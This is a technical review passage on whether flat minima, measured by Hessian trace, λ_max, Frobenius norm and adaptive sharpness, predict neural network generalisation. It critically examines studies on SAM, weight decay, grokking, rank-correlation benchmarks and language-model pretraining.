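The loss in this model is convex, so it has no separate sharp and flat basins. The penalty adds at most 4 to the trace, if the measured loss includes it at all. The more accurate models really were sharper, although the step from 94.00% to 94.08% is only four more digits classified correctly.

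A network with one hidden layer gained more from weight decay, which raised its accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% and its reported Frobenius norm from 0.12 to 0.16. Its training accuracy fell slightly. In a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 73.12% to 77.36% and the reported norm became 60 times as large.

The residual network's normalisation layers provide another explanation. Weight decay stops the weights before these layers from growing, so it would raise the measured curvature even if confidence stayed the same. Logistic regression has no normalisation layers, so it is cleaner evidence for the confidence effect.

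Granziol also trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100 with two optimisers, SGD and Gadam. The Gadam network was more accurate, but its λ_max was 30 to 40 times as large. The two runs also used different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the Gadam network sharper.

Granziol concludes that researchers should abandon the trace, the Frobenius norm and λ_max when they study generalisation, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion. They contradict the claim that sharpness correlates with poor generalisation among networks with different weight decay, and they show that weight decay doesn't improve accuracy by reducing these measures. They don't test whether sharpness predicts generalisation among networks with the same weight decay, or whether penalising sharpness improves generalisation.

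### Five ways to change λ_max

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) varied five training choices and recorded λ_max and test accuracy. Most of their experiments used VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it classified 99% of the training images correctly.

One of the five choices was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In its ideal form, SAM minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. At a minimum of the training loss, that highest loss equals the training loss plus ½ρ²λ_max to second order.

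| Change | Effect on λ_max | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | Stays about the same |
| SAM with larger ρ, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| SAM with larger ρ, large batches | Falls | Stays the same or drops slightly |
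| Dropout up to a probability of 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Much more dropout | Falls further | Drops |
| Batch normalisation, small learning rate | Little change | Drops |
| Batch normalisation, large learning rate | Little change | Rises |

With small batches, increasing the learning rate or ρ lowered λ_max and improved test accuracy, as the flat-minimum theory predicts. With large batches, the same changes still lowered λ_max but no longer improved accuracy. Some small-batch and large-batch runs had nearly equal λ_max but clearly different accuracy, so a low λ_max was not enough to ensure high accuracy.

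These results count against λ_max as a general cause of better generalisation, but some are stronger evidence than others. Heavy dropout can damage a network in other ways and so hide any benefit from flatness. SAM is a more direct test because it is designed to reduce sharpness, but its failure with large batches depended on the architecture. When Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG-11, SAM improved accuracy with large batches too, although they used only one random seed.

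Raising the learning rate and batch size together helps separate the effect of λ_max from that of the trace. Kaur and colleagues kept the ratio of batch size B to learning rate η at 20,000 while raising η from 0.005 to 0.025. This lowers the stability limit on λ_max, 2/η, from 400 to 80, but the limit on the trace for SGD on a quadratic loss, 2B/η, stays at 40,000. Unchanged accuracy is therefore evidence against a role for λ_max but compatible with one for the trace. Kaur and colleagues warn that their findings need not hold for the trace.

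Stopping all the networks at 99% training accuracy doesn't make them equally confident, because two networks can make the same decisions with very different outputs. Some of the differences in λ_max may therefore reflect differences in confidence.

### Do the flattest networks generalise?

The examples so far contradict the strong claim, that the flatter of two networks generalises better. The weak claim, that the flattest networks generalise, needs a different test. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) showed that whether the weak claim holds can depend on small details of the architecture.

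The task is to predict the product of the first two numbers in a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. Sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, and the loss is squared error, so differences in confidence don't affect it. The "flattest" networks are those with the smallest trace among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, all the flattest networks provably generalise, with an error of at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. The result no longer holds when the hidden units have biases, because a unit can then respond to only one training example.

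*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) gives a simple version of such a network, whose inputs are lists of d entries, each 1 or −1. For each training example xᵢ, the network has one hidden unit with weights rxᵢ and bias −r(d − 1), where r is a positive number. On xᵢ, the unit's input is rd − r(d − 1) = r, and an outgoing weight of 1/r or −1/r turns this into the right label. Any other list differs from xᵢ in at least one entry, so the unit's input is at most −r and the unit outputs zero. The network therefore memorises every training example and outputs zero on everything else.

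Another network with the same r uses just four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and labels every input correctly. In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training example. The squared length of the output's gradient is

r² + (d + 1)/r².

The r² term comes from the outgoing weight, and the rest comes from the incoming weights and the bias. If the loss is half the squared error, the whole expression is also the trace of the Hessian, so the memorising network and the correct network are equally flat. At r² = √(d + 1), both have the smallest trace possible for any network that fits the data.

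Without biases, a unit that is off for an input x is on for −x (unless its weighted input is exactly zero). Each unit therefore responds to about half of all inputs and can't isolate one example.

The memorising network is even flatter than the correct one when measured by λ_max. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is an average of n matrices with one nonzero eigenvalue each, so λ_max is at least the trace divided by n. The memorising network reaches this minimum because every example uses its own unit. In the correct network, examples share units and their gradients overlap, which raises λ_max. With d = 30, n = 100 and r = 1, both traces are 32, but the memorising network's λ_max is 0.32 and the correct network's is typically at least 1.3.

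Wen and colleagues also trained networks with SAM on 100 training examples with 30 inputs each, using a batch size of one. They included simplified versions of batch normalisation and layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units for each example separately.

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
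| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test accuracy began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, SAM learned the rule almost perfectly. Equally flat memorising solutions exist for that network, so something other than a small trace must have led SAM to the one that generalises. A sharpness penalty can therefore help even when flatness alone doesn't explain the result.

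### Flat networks that fit noisy labels

Logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, creates another way for the weak claim to fail. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study networks with one input and one hidden layer. Their counterexample has n equally spaced training inputs with arbitrary labels, including purely random ones. They construct a network whose output at every training input has the correct sign and size γ, and prove that its λ_max is at most a constant times

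(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

We can make this bound as small as we like by increasing γ. Going from γ = 10 to γ = 20 reduces it by a factor of about 11,000, and the network still fits every noisy label. By contrast, earlier work proved that with squared error, every network of this kind that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

The network here generalises poorly but can be arbitrarily flat. Layer rescaling, by contrast, can sharpen a network that generalises well, but can flatten one that generalises poorly only up to a limit.

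Flatness still helps in part of the input range. An input is uncertain if the magnitude of the network's output there is below some threshold. Qiao and Wang show that a low λ_max limits how sharply the network's function can bend between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain training inputs. They also prove a bound on the excess loss over an interval inside the region where the true function is uncertain. The bound shrinks like n^(−2/5), so halving it takes between five and six times as many examples in the interval. The theorem assumes that the outputs are bounded, the network fits the interval's training data at least as well as the true function, and the excess loss over the whole range already tends to zero.

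In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not converge to the flat networks that fit all the noise, especially when there were many examples. The theorem shows that a low λ_max alone can't guarantee generalisation, but not that ordinary training often produces these counterexamples.

### The dispute over grokking

Some networks fit their training data early, stay near chance on new data for a long time, and then suddenly begin to generalise. This is called grokking, and it lets researchers compare memorising and generalising networks on the same task.

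Han, Adilova and colleagues argued in 2025 that flatness is necessary for a network to change from memorising to generalising. Harwani reports that when they pushed training towards sharper solutions, generalisation came later. Their measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature in one layer with the size of its weights so that it withstands layer rescaling. Despite the name, larger values mean a sharper network.

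Harwani tested whether flatness is enough for a network to generalise. Transformers with one or two layers were trained to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. None of the 20 runs without regularisation grokked, nor did any of the 180 runs with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) alone. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used SAM, 99% grokked. The table gives averages for the one-layer transformer and addition modulo 113.

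| Training | Runs that grokked | Final accuracy on unseen pairs | λ_max | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM alone, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.27 | 2,072 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were thousands of times as flat as those trained with weight decay alone, yet they had not learned the rule, so flatness alone is not enough to make a network generalise. Much of this flatness may come from the networks' confidence, because nothing stopped their outputs from growing. Harwani notes that relative flatness also changes with confidence.

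But Han and colleagues claimed that flatness is necessary, not that it is enough. The last row is more relevant to their claim, because those networks generalised almost perfectly with a relative flatness about 40 times that of the unregularised, memorising networks. Generalisation therefore doesn't require any particular low value. However, these measurements were taken at the end of training, so they don't show how sharp the networks were when they began to generalise. Han and colleagues could also be right that a push towards sharpness delays generalisation, although the push might interfere with learning in other ways.

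Combined with weight decay, SAM cut the number of passes needed to grok by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so computing time would fall by closer to a factor of two. Adding SAM made the final networks about 23 times as sharp in the one-layer example, but it reduced λ_max from tens of thousands to below 300 in the two-layer networks. The speed-up therefore did not depend on ending at a flatter minimum than weight decay alone produced.

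Harwani uses the memorising and correct ReLU networks described above to explain the role of weight decay. With d = 30, n = 100 and r = 1, the sum of the squared weights is 87,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the correct one. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the correct network, even though the traces are equal.

The explanation for SAM's speed-up is less convincing. Harwani approximates SAM as gradient descent with each curvature λ replaced by λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with ρ. The memorising network can then be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM would leave it sooner. But the correct network has at least as large a λ_max at the same r, so by the same calculation SAM destabilises the correct network whenever it destabilises the memorising one. The argument therefore doesn't explain why SAM would favour the network that generalises.

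### Better image classifiers that are sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared common regularisation methods on larger networks. For each architecture and data set, they trained ten networks per method, using the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of training data for every method. These are their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy calculated from the reported gap.

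| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Ranking these methods from flattest to sharpest also ranks them from worst to best, the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. The Fisher-Rao norm gave the same order. But the greater sharpness did not cause the improvement. Weight decay alone made the networks sharper with almost no change in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it quadrupled relative flatness (higher values mean a sharper network), while accuracy went from 53.0% to 52.1%.

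Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network learns. They support this by training small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other. When they moved the circles closer together, every network still classified all the training and test points correctly, but the networks were sharper. A sharp minimum can therefore result from a tight boundary between the classes rather than from memorisation.

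Differences in confidence could explain at least part of these results more simply. The baseline fits every training image and can keep raising its outputs, which reduces its curvature. Augmentation changes the images throughout training, so the network can't become as confident on them. The two methods that use augmentation are also the only ones that don't reach 100% training accuracy. In the circles experiment, networks trained on closer classes may also have smaller outputs after the same number of training steps. Comparing networks at equal training loss would help separate the effect of confidence from that of complexity.

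The direction of the correlation also depends on which networks a study pools. Among 240 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps in the unregularised group, but not in the group trained with augmentation and SAM. SAM improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 while making the networks sharper. On TinyImageNet, a harder data set, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the networks slightly flatter.

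### The flattest points gradient descent can reach

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) pushed λ_max to its lowest possible value. They trained several image classifiers on subsets of 5,000 images, using a method that doubles or halves the step size at each iteration to find nearly the largest one that still lets gradient descent converge.

With squared error averaged over K classes, λ_max is at least 2/K if the last layer has biases. Changing one of these biases changes one output by the same amount, so the curvature along that bias is exactly 2/K. For ten classes, this lower bound is 0.2.

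Some runs reached this floor within 100 steps and then stopped learning. Their accuracy was that of random guessing. With ten classes, their training loss stayed near 0.09, the loss from giving every class an output of 0.1. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the units output approximately zero. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles, not minima.

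When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below K, λ_max stayed slightly above the floor. Many of the runs that had failed then reached low training loss, often with better test accuracy than runs that used a competing method for choosing step sizes.

These failed networks are the flattest possible, but they don't refute the weak claim about trained networks, because they never fitted their training data. Their generalisation gap is close to zero, since their accuracy is at chance on both training and test images. They do show that minimising sharpness for its own sake is risky, because a network whose output barely depends on its input can be very flat. A sharpness penalty is therefore useful only if training still reduces the loss.

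## How well do the plain Hessian measures rank trained networks?

Even if some sharp networks generalise well, sharpness could still order most pairs of networks correctly. Ranking studies measure how often it does. Researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, compute a sharpness measure and the generalisation gap for each, and check how well the two orderings agree.

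Studies that compare these measures usually stop training every network at the same training loss. Otherwise some networks would fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would predict part of the generalisation gap. Stopping at the same loss also removes much of the confidence effect, which makes a classifier flatter as its loss approaches zero.

### Kendall's τ

A measure orders a pair of networks correctly if the network with the larger value also has the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's rank correlation τ is the share of pairs the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal and about 0 for a random ordering.

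Suppose we train four networks, using two widths (numbers of units per layer) and two batch sizes, and get these made-up results:

| Network | Width | Batch size | λ_max | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narrow | Small | 10 | 12 points |
| B | Narrow | Large | 40 | 16 points |
| C | Wide | Small | 20 | 10 points |
| D | Wide | Large | 50 | 14 points |

λ_max orders four of the six pairs correctly (AB, AD, BC and CD) and two wrongly (AC and BD), so τ = 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33.

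If no values are tied, τ is the share of pairs that the measure orders correctly, p, minus the share it orders incorrectly, 1 − p. This gives p = (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.48 means the measure orders 74% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One hyperparameter at a time

In the example, λ_max ranks two networks correctly whenever they differ only in batch size and incorrectly whenever they differ only in width, but the pooled τ of 0.33 doesn't show this. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a granulated τ. This version takes τ within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as width or batch size), averages the values for each hyperparameter, and then averages over the hyperparameters. In the example, τ is 1 for batch size and −1 for width,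 so the granulated value is 0.

A single influential hyperparameter can also make a pooled correlation high. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that identifies the depth of every network but ranks networks of equal depth at random. On their networks, this measure would have a pooled τ of 0.362 but a granulated value of only 0.11.

Even a high granulated value does not show that flatness causes good generalisation, because a hyperparameter might affect sharpness and the gap separately.

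### The first large rankings

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters with three values each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01. They then compared more than 40 measures, many based on the size of the weights, and found that sharpness measures predicted generalisation best overall.

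The most successful measure is based on the largest perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction. The smaller this perturbation, the sharper the network. The measure had a pooled τ of 0.484 and a granulated value of 0.516, and its τ was positive for each of the seven hyperparameters. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. That ranking had a higher pooled τ, 0.714, but a slightly lower granulated value, 0.487.

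These were perturbation measures, not Hessian norms. A perturbation that raises the training error from almost zero to 10% can go well beyond the region where the second-order expansion holds, so the results are weak evidence about λ_max, the trace or the Frobenius norm. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Hessians scaled to the size of the weights and found that the size of the perturbation typically mattered much more than the choice between the trace and λ_max.

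Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction, so they looked for the comparison in which each measure did worst. Each comparison used two settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two or three layers, with ten random seeds per setting, which gave 100 pairs of networks. They tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, and every measure ordered all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison.

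Many measures failed in most comparisons where the depth changed. One of the better measures did well when the depth changed from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. However, most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set.

Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation gap was no larger than the noise between random seeds. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained. A τ near zero for width can therefore mean that there was almost nothing to predict, and averaging over all pairs hides this.

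The worst case is a suitable test for a measure that is supposed to explain generalisation. This test is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants a hint about which of two networks is better, and some of the measures rarely failed in 90% of the comparisons. But after this study, a good average is not enough to support the claim that flatness explains generalisation.

### All three surrogates on 2,916 networks

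Bisla and colleagues compared λ_max, the Frobenius norm and the trace. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three values each of width, batch size, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They also trained with and without batch normalisation, and with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They ran all 972 combinations with three random seeds each, for a total of 2,916 networks. They stopped training at a loss of about 0.01, as Jiang and colleagues had done, and discarded the networks that did not reach it.

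The table gives τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. The last column gives τ between the hyperparameter itself and the gap. A negative value there means that raising the setting, or adding the component, tends to reduce the gap.

| What varies | λ_max | Frobenius norm | Trace | The hyperparameter itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Momentum | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.938 | −0.971 |
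| Learning rate | 0.598 | 0.763 | 0.665 | −0.793 |
| Skip connections | −0.148 | 0.077 | 0.229 | −0.269 |
| Width | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.158 | −0.680 |
| Batch normalisation | −0.089 | −0.094 | −0.081 | −0.096 |
| Average of these six | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | |
| All networks | 0.415 | 0.481 | 0.538 | |

Across all networks, λ_max orders 71% of pairs correctly, the Frobenius norm 74% and the trace 77%. Bisla and colleagues count any τ above 0.35 as strong, so all three correlations are strong by their standard. But the overall values combine nearly perfect rankings for batch size and momentum with nearly useless ones for batch normalisation and width.

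The measures do best on the settings that control the optimiser's noise and step size. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also tighten the stability limits on curvature, so we would expect them to produce flatter networks whether or not flatness improves generalisation. The last column shows that batch size alone ranks the generalisation gaps slightly better than λ_max does, and that momentum and learning rate alone each do better than any of the three measures. The Hessian therefore adds little here if we already know how the networks were trained.

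The results for weight decay follow the same pattern, with lower values. The Frobenius norm scored 0.304 and the trace 0.328, while the amount of weight decay alone scored −0.314.

The measures fail for different reasons on width and batch normalisation. Wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps in about 84% of comparisons, but the three measures hardly changed with width. Adding batch normalisation raised all three measures in more than 99% of comparisons but had little consistent effect on the gap, which fell only slightly more often than it rose.

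This supports comparing curvature only within one architecture. It also means the measures fail the worst-case test of Dziugaite and colleagues. The average τ for λ_max and skip connections is −0.148, so λ_max must have been wrong more often than right in at least some groups of networks.

### Is the trace really the best of the three?

The trace ranked the networks best and λ_max worst, both over all networks and on average across the six hyperparameters. Two details of the method make this comparison less certain.

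The method description doesn't make clear whether Bisla and colleagues estimated the trace with the proper quadrature weights or by simply summing their 100 eigenvalues, which would miss much of the spectrum's bulk.

Before measuring each network, they also balanced it by dividing the weights of every filter (the weights that produce one output channel) by their length and storing that length as a fixed factor in the network. This multiplies the curvature along a filter's weights by the square of its original length. The results therefore apply to a Hessian corrected for each filter's scale, and the uncorrected Hessian might rank the networks differently.

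The study's preferred measure had a higher overall τ of 0.606. It is the average training loss after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. But its τ for width was −0.762. The balancing may explain this. In a standard ResNet-18, the largest filters have 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, so the noise added to one of them has a length of about 0.01 × √4,608 = 0.68, while the filter has a length of about 1. At half the width, the noise has a length of only 0.48. Wider networks therefore receive more noise relative to their weights and look sharper, although they generalise better. The measure's τ averages 0.44 over the six hyperparameters in the table, including width, which is lower than the trace's average.

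Training methods that aim for flat minima provide a further test. Bisla and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD, with SAM and with their own method, which minimises the average loss under noise. SAM produced the smallest Frobenius norm in all six cases but the lowest test error in only one. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, their own method had the lowest error, 30.0% against SAM's 36.2%, but its Frobenius norm was 11 times as large as SAM's. The six cases give 18 within-case pairs of methods, and the Frobenius norm orders 11 of them correctly (τ = 0.22). This is a rough estimate because each method had only one network per case.

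The measures did better in an experiment on double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Bisla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. λ_max, the Frobenius norm and the trace all followed the rise and fall of the error, so the measures can sometimes track the effect of width. These networks cover a much wider range of sizes, and those in the middle of the range lose much accuracy by fitting the wrong labels.

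### Larger ranges give larger correlations

τ values from different studies are hard to compare, because τ depends on how much the networks in a study differ. Jiang and colleagues used batch sizes from 32 to 128, and batch size alone ranked the gaps with a τ of 0.652. Bisla and colleagues got 0.988 with batch sizes from 32 to 512. A wider range produces larger differences in the gap, which are easier to distinguish from the noise between seeds. The best sharpness measure of Jiang and colleagues has an overall τ of 0.484 and the Frobenius norm has 0.481, but these similar values do not mean that the two measures are equally good.

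### A different optimiser can break the correlation

Bisla and colleagues trained all the networks in their ranking using SGD with varying amounts of momentum. Zhang and colleagues tested other optimisers. They trained small fully connected networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 correctly labelled images. To produce networks with different test errors, they added between 0 and 500 wrongly labelled images to the training data. Every network classified the 500 correctly labelled images perfectly, but those trained on more wrong labels did worse on new images.

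With SGD, flatter networks tended to generalise better, although the correlation was loose. It largely disappeared with Adam, and also disappeared with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat regions. Each comparison was among networks trained with the same optimiser, so a difference in scale between SGD and Adam can't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a worst-case perturbation measure, but they found the same loss of correlation with Adam for the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian and for the product of the 50 largest eigenvalues.

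Another predictor worked with all three optimisers. It estimates how likely a network with random weights is to make the same predictions as the trained network. The networks therefore still differed measurably, but local curvature no longer reflected the difference.

The breakdown was weaker for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and did not occur with full-batch gradient descent. The experiment also used artificially wrong labels, and Jiang and colleagues warn that results from such studies may not carry over to typical networks, whose differences in accuracy are smaller and have other causes. Even so, it shows that a correlation found with SGD cannot be relied on to rank networks trained with Adam. This is a serious limitation because Adam and its variants are standard for transformers.

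### Choosing a checkpoint, and spectra with large negative eigenvalues

Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, found that λ_max can be misleading even for ranking checkpoints from a single training run, which should be easier because the architecture, data and optimiser are fixed. In a vision transformer, the eigenvalues kept shrinking towards zero long after accuracy had levelled off. This is the confidence effect again, and it means that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest λ_max favours late ones.

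Gabdullin compared it with a rule that picks the checkpoint where the most negative eigenvalue is smallest relative to the largest positive one. The networks were trained on CINIC-10 without its CIFAR-10 images and tested on CIFAR-10, so the test measures transfer to a related data set as well as ordinary generalisation.

| Network | Lowest λ_max | Smallest relative negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
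| ResNet-20 | 55.4% (epoch 1,000) | 56.9% (epoch 300) |
| Vision transformer | 56.4% (epoch 900) | 56.8% (epoch 450) |

The ratio has the advantage of staying the same if all eigenvalues shrink by the same factor. But the improvements are small, and one run per network is too few to show that the rule is reliable.

The rule also requires a suitable spectrum. Gabdullin calls a spectrum mainly positive if its most negative eigenvalue is less than 0.6 times its largest positive one in magnitude, and mainly negative otherwise. Networks trained with SGD or AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay) had mainly positive spectra in all the experiments. An existing vision transformer had a mainly negative spectrum, although it reached 88% accuracy on ImageNet and 82% on a newer test set. A criterion that treats large negative eigenvalues as a sign of poor training would have rejected this network.

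Gabdullin attributes mainly negative spectra to optimisers that alter the gradients, for instance by averaging or clipping them, and recommends against using Hessian criteria for such networks. In one example, a vision transformer's spectrum switched from mainly positive to mainly negative between epochs 86 and 87 of training with AdaHessian, an optimiser that uses averaged estimates of curvature. But the explanation needs correcting, because the Hessian depends only on the loss and the current weights. Altered gradients can affect it only by leading training to different weights, where the loss really does have strong negative curvature.

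The three surrogates treat negative eigenvalues differently, so a ranking that includes both types of spectrum may depend more on that treatment than on how sharp the networks are.

### The trace and language models

With enough text, a language model can train on new examples at every step, so its training and test losses hardly differ. But models with the same loss still vary in how well they do on other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether the trace of the Hessian predicts this downstream performance.

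They used artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models until their loss was close to that minimum. One data set came from a random grammar, and the downstream task was to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. They trained one transformer with 235 million weights in the usual way, and another with an additional objective meant to worsen its downstream performance.

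| Training | Pre-training loss | Trace | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.20 | 8.01 | 55.7% |
| With the damaging objective | 3.20 | 19.34 | 50.2% |

The trace also kept falling when training continued after the loss had levelled off, while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar data and by 4.0 on another artificial data set. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare these models on the same loss surface, Liu and colleagues treated each smaller model as a larger one with repeated weights.

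Their explanation resembles the one for label noise. The next word is never completely predictable, so the gradient noise doesn't vanish even at the lowest possible loss. At that loss, the covariance of the gradient for one example equals the Hessian, so SGD again drifts towards a smaller Hessian trace without changing the loss.

This explains why the trace falls, but not why a smaller trace should help with other tasks. Liu and colleagues address the second question with a proof for a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets. Some solutions count the brackets, while others combine many random features that largely cancel one another. Cancellation increases the trace, so the flattest solution is one that counts, as the downstream task requires.

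The experiments have the same weakness as the image rankings. Training time, model size and the additional objective each predict downstream accuracy on their own, and the study doesn't test whether the trace still predicts it when these are held fixed. The models were also trained with AdamW, while the theory is about SGD. The result makes the trace worth testing on models trained on real text before using it to rank them.

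### Does the rest of the spectrum help?

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, cite the language-model result in support of the trace but argue that neither the trace nor λ_max is enough. At the edge of stability, training doesn't settle at one point, so they study the set of weights that the optimiser keeps visiting. Small displacements grow along eigenvectors with curvature above 2/η and shrink along those with curvature between 0 and 2/η. The balance between growth and shrinkage determines the set's dimension, which Tuci and colleagues use to prove a bound on the largest generalisation gap within the set. Since every eigenvalue contributes, two networks with the same trace and λ_max can have different bounds. Their experiments on small networks and on GPT-2 support the theory.

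*Flatness After All?* (2025) ranks measures computed from the Fisher matrix, which is built from gradients and closely related to the Hessian. The soft rank, which roughly counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, had a τ of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, and the trace and the largest eigenvalue did much worse. But Bisla and colleagues tested a count of the same kind, with a threshold of 1, and its overall τ was only 0.326, the lowest of their Hessian measures. The success of such a count may therefore depend heavily on the threshold or on the networks.

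The logarithm of the determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, is just as sensitive to details. It is the measure closest to the description-length argument for flat minima. In *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), the plain Hessian version correlated negatively with the generalisation gap on all six tasks, from −0.20 to −0.61, so flatter networks tended to have larger gaps. *Flatness After All?* divided each eigenvalue by a threshold and added 1 before taking the logarithm, and got much better results with this version than with the trace. Without this change, an eigenvalue of 0.000001 contributes −13.8 and an eigenvalue of 10 only 2.3, so the total mostly reflects the millions of eigenvalues near zero that Lanczos iteration cannot resolve.

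## Do measures that ignore rescaling predict generalisation better?

Rescaling a network's layers can change plain Hessian measures without changing the network's outputs. Several groups have built measures that are unaffected by such rescaling. On small image classifiers, some of these measures predict the generalisation gap better than λ_max or the trace. But in every setting that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested with large transformers, adaptive sharpness, a widely used measure of this kind, failed to predict generalisation.

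### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness scales each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight. For small perturbations, this amounts to replacing the Hessian H with

H_a = diag(|w|) H diag(|w|),

where diag(|w|) is the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. In the two-weight ReLU network at a perfect fit, H has rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²), so every entry of H_a is (w₁w₂)² = 1. The eigenvalues of H_a are 2 and 0 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at (1000, 0.001). Over the same three points, λ_max of H grows from 2 to about a million.

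The same cancellation occurs for any rescaling that preserves the network's function. If the rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it divides that weight's row and column in H by c, and diag(|w|) multiplies them by c, which undoes the division. H_a therefore stays the same, and so do its eigenvalues. Such rescalings include using a separate factor for each hidden unit, scaling the weights before a normalisation layer, and moving a factor from the query matrix to the key matrix in attention.

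The average-case version of adaptive sharpness is the mean rise in the loss when each weight wᵢ receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. For small ρ, it equals ½ρ² times the trace of H_a. The worst-case version is the largest rise within a limit on the relative perturbation. If its length is limited to ρ, the rise at a minimum is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of H_a. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly limit each weight's change to a fraction ρ of its size instead. They search for the largest rise with about 20 steps of gradient ascent.

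Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021, along with ASAM, a version of SAM that uses it. They found that adaptive sharpness correlated with generalisation better than plain sharpness did, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this evidence came only from small data sets such as CIFAR-10.

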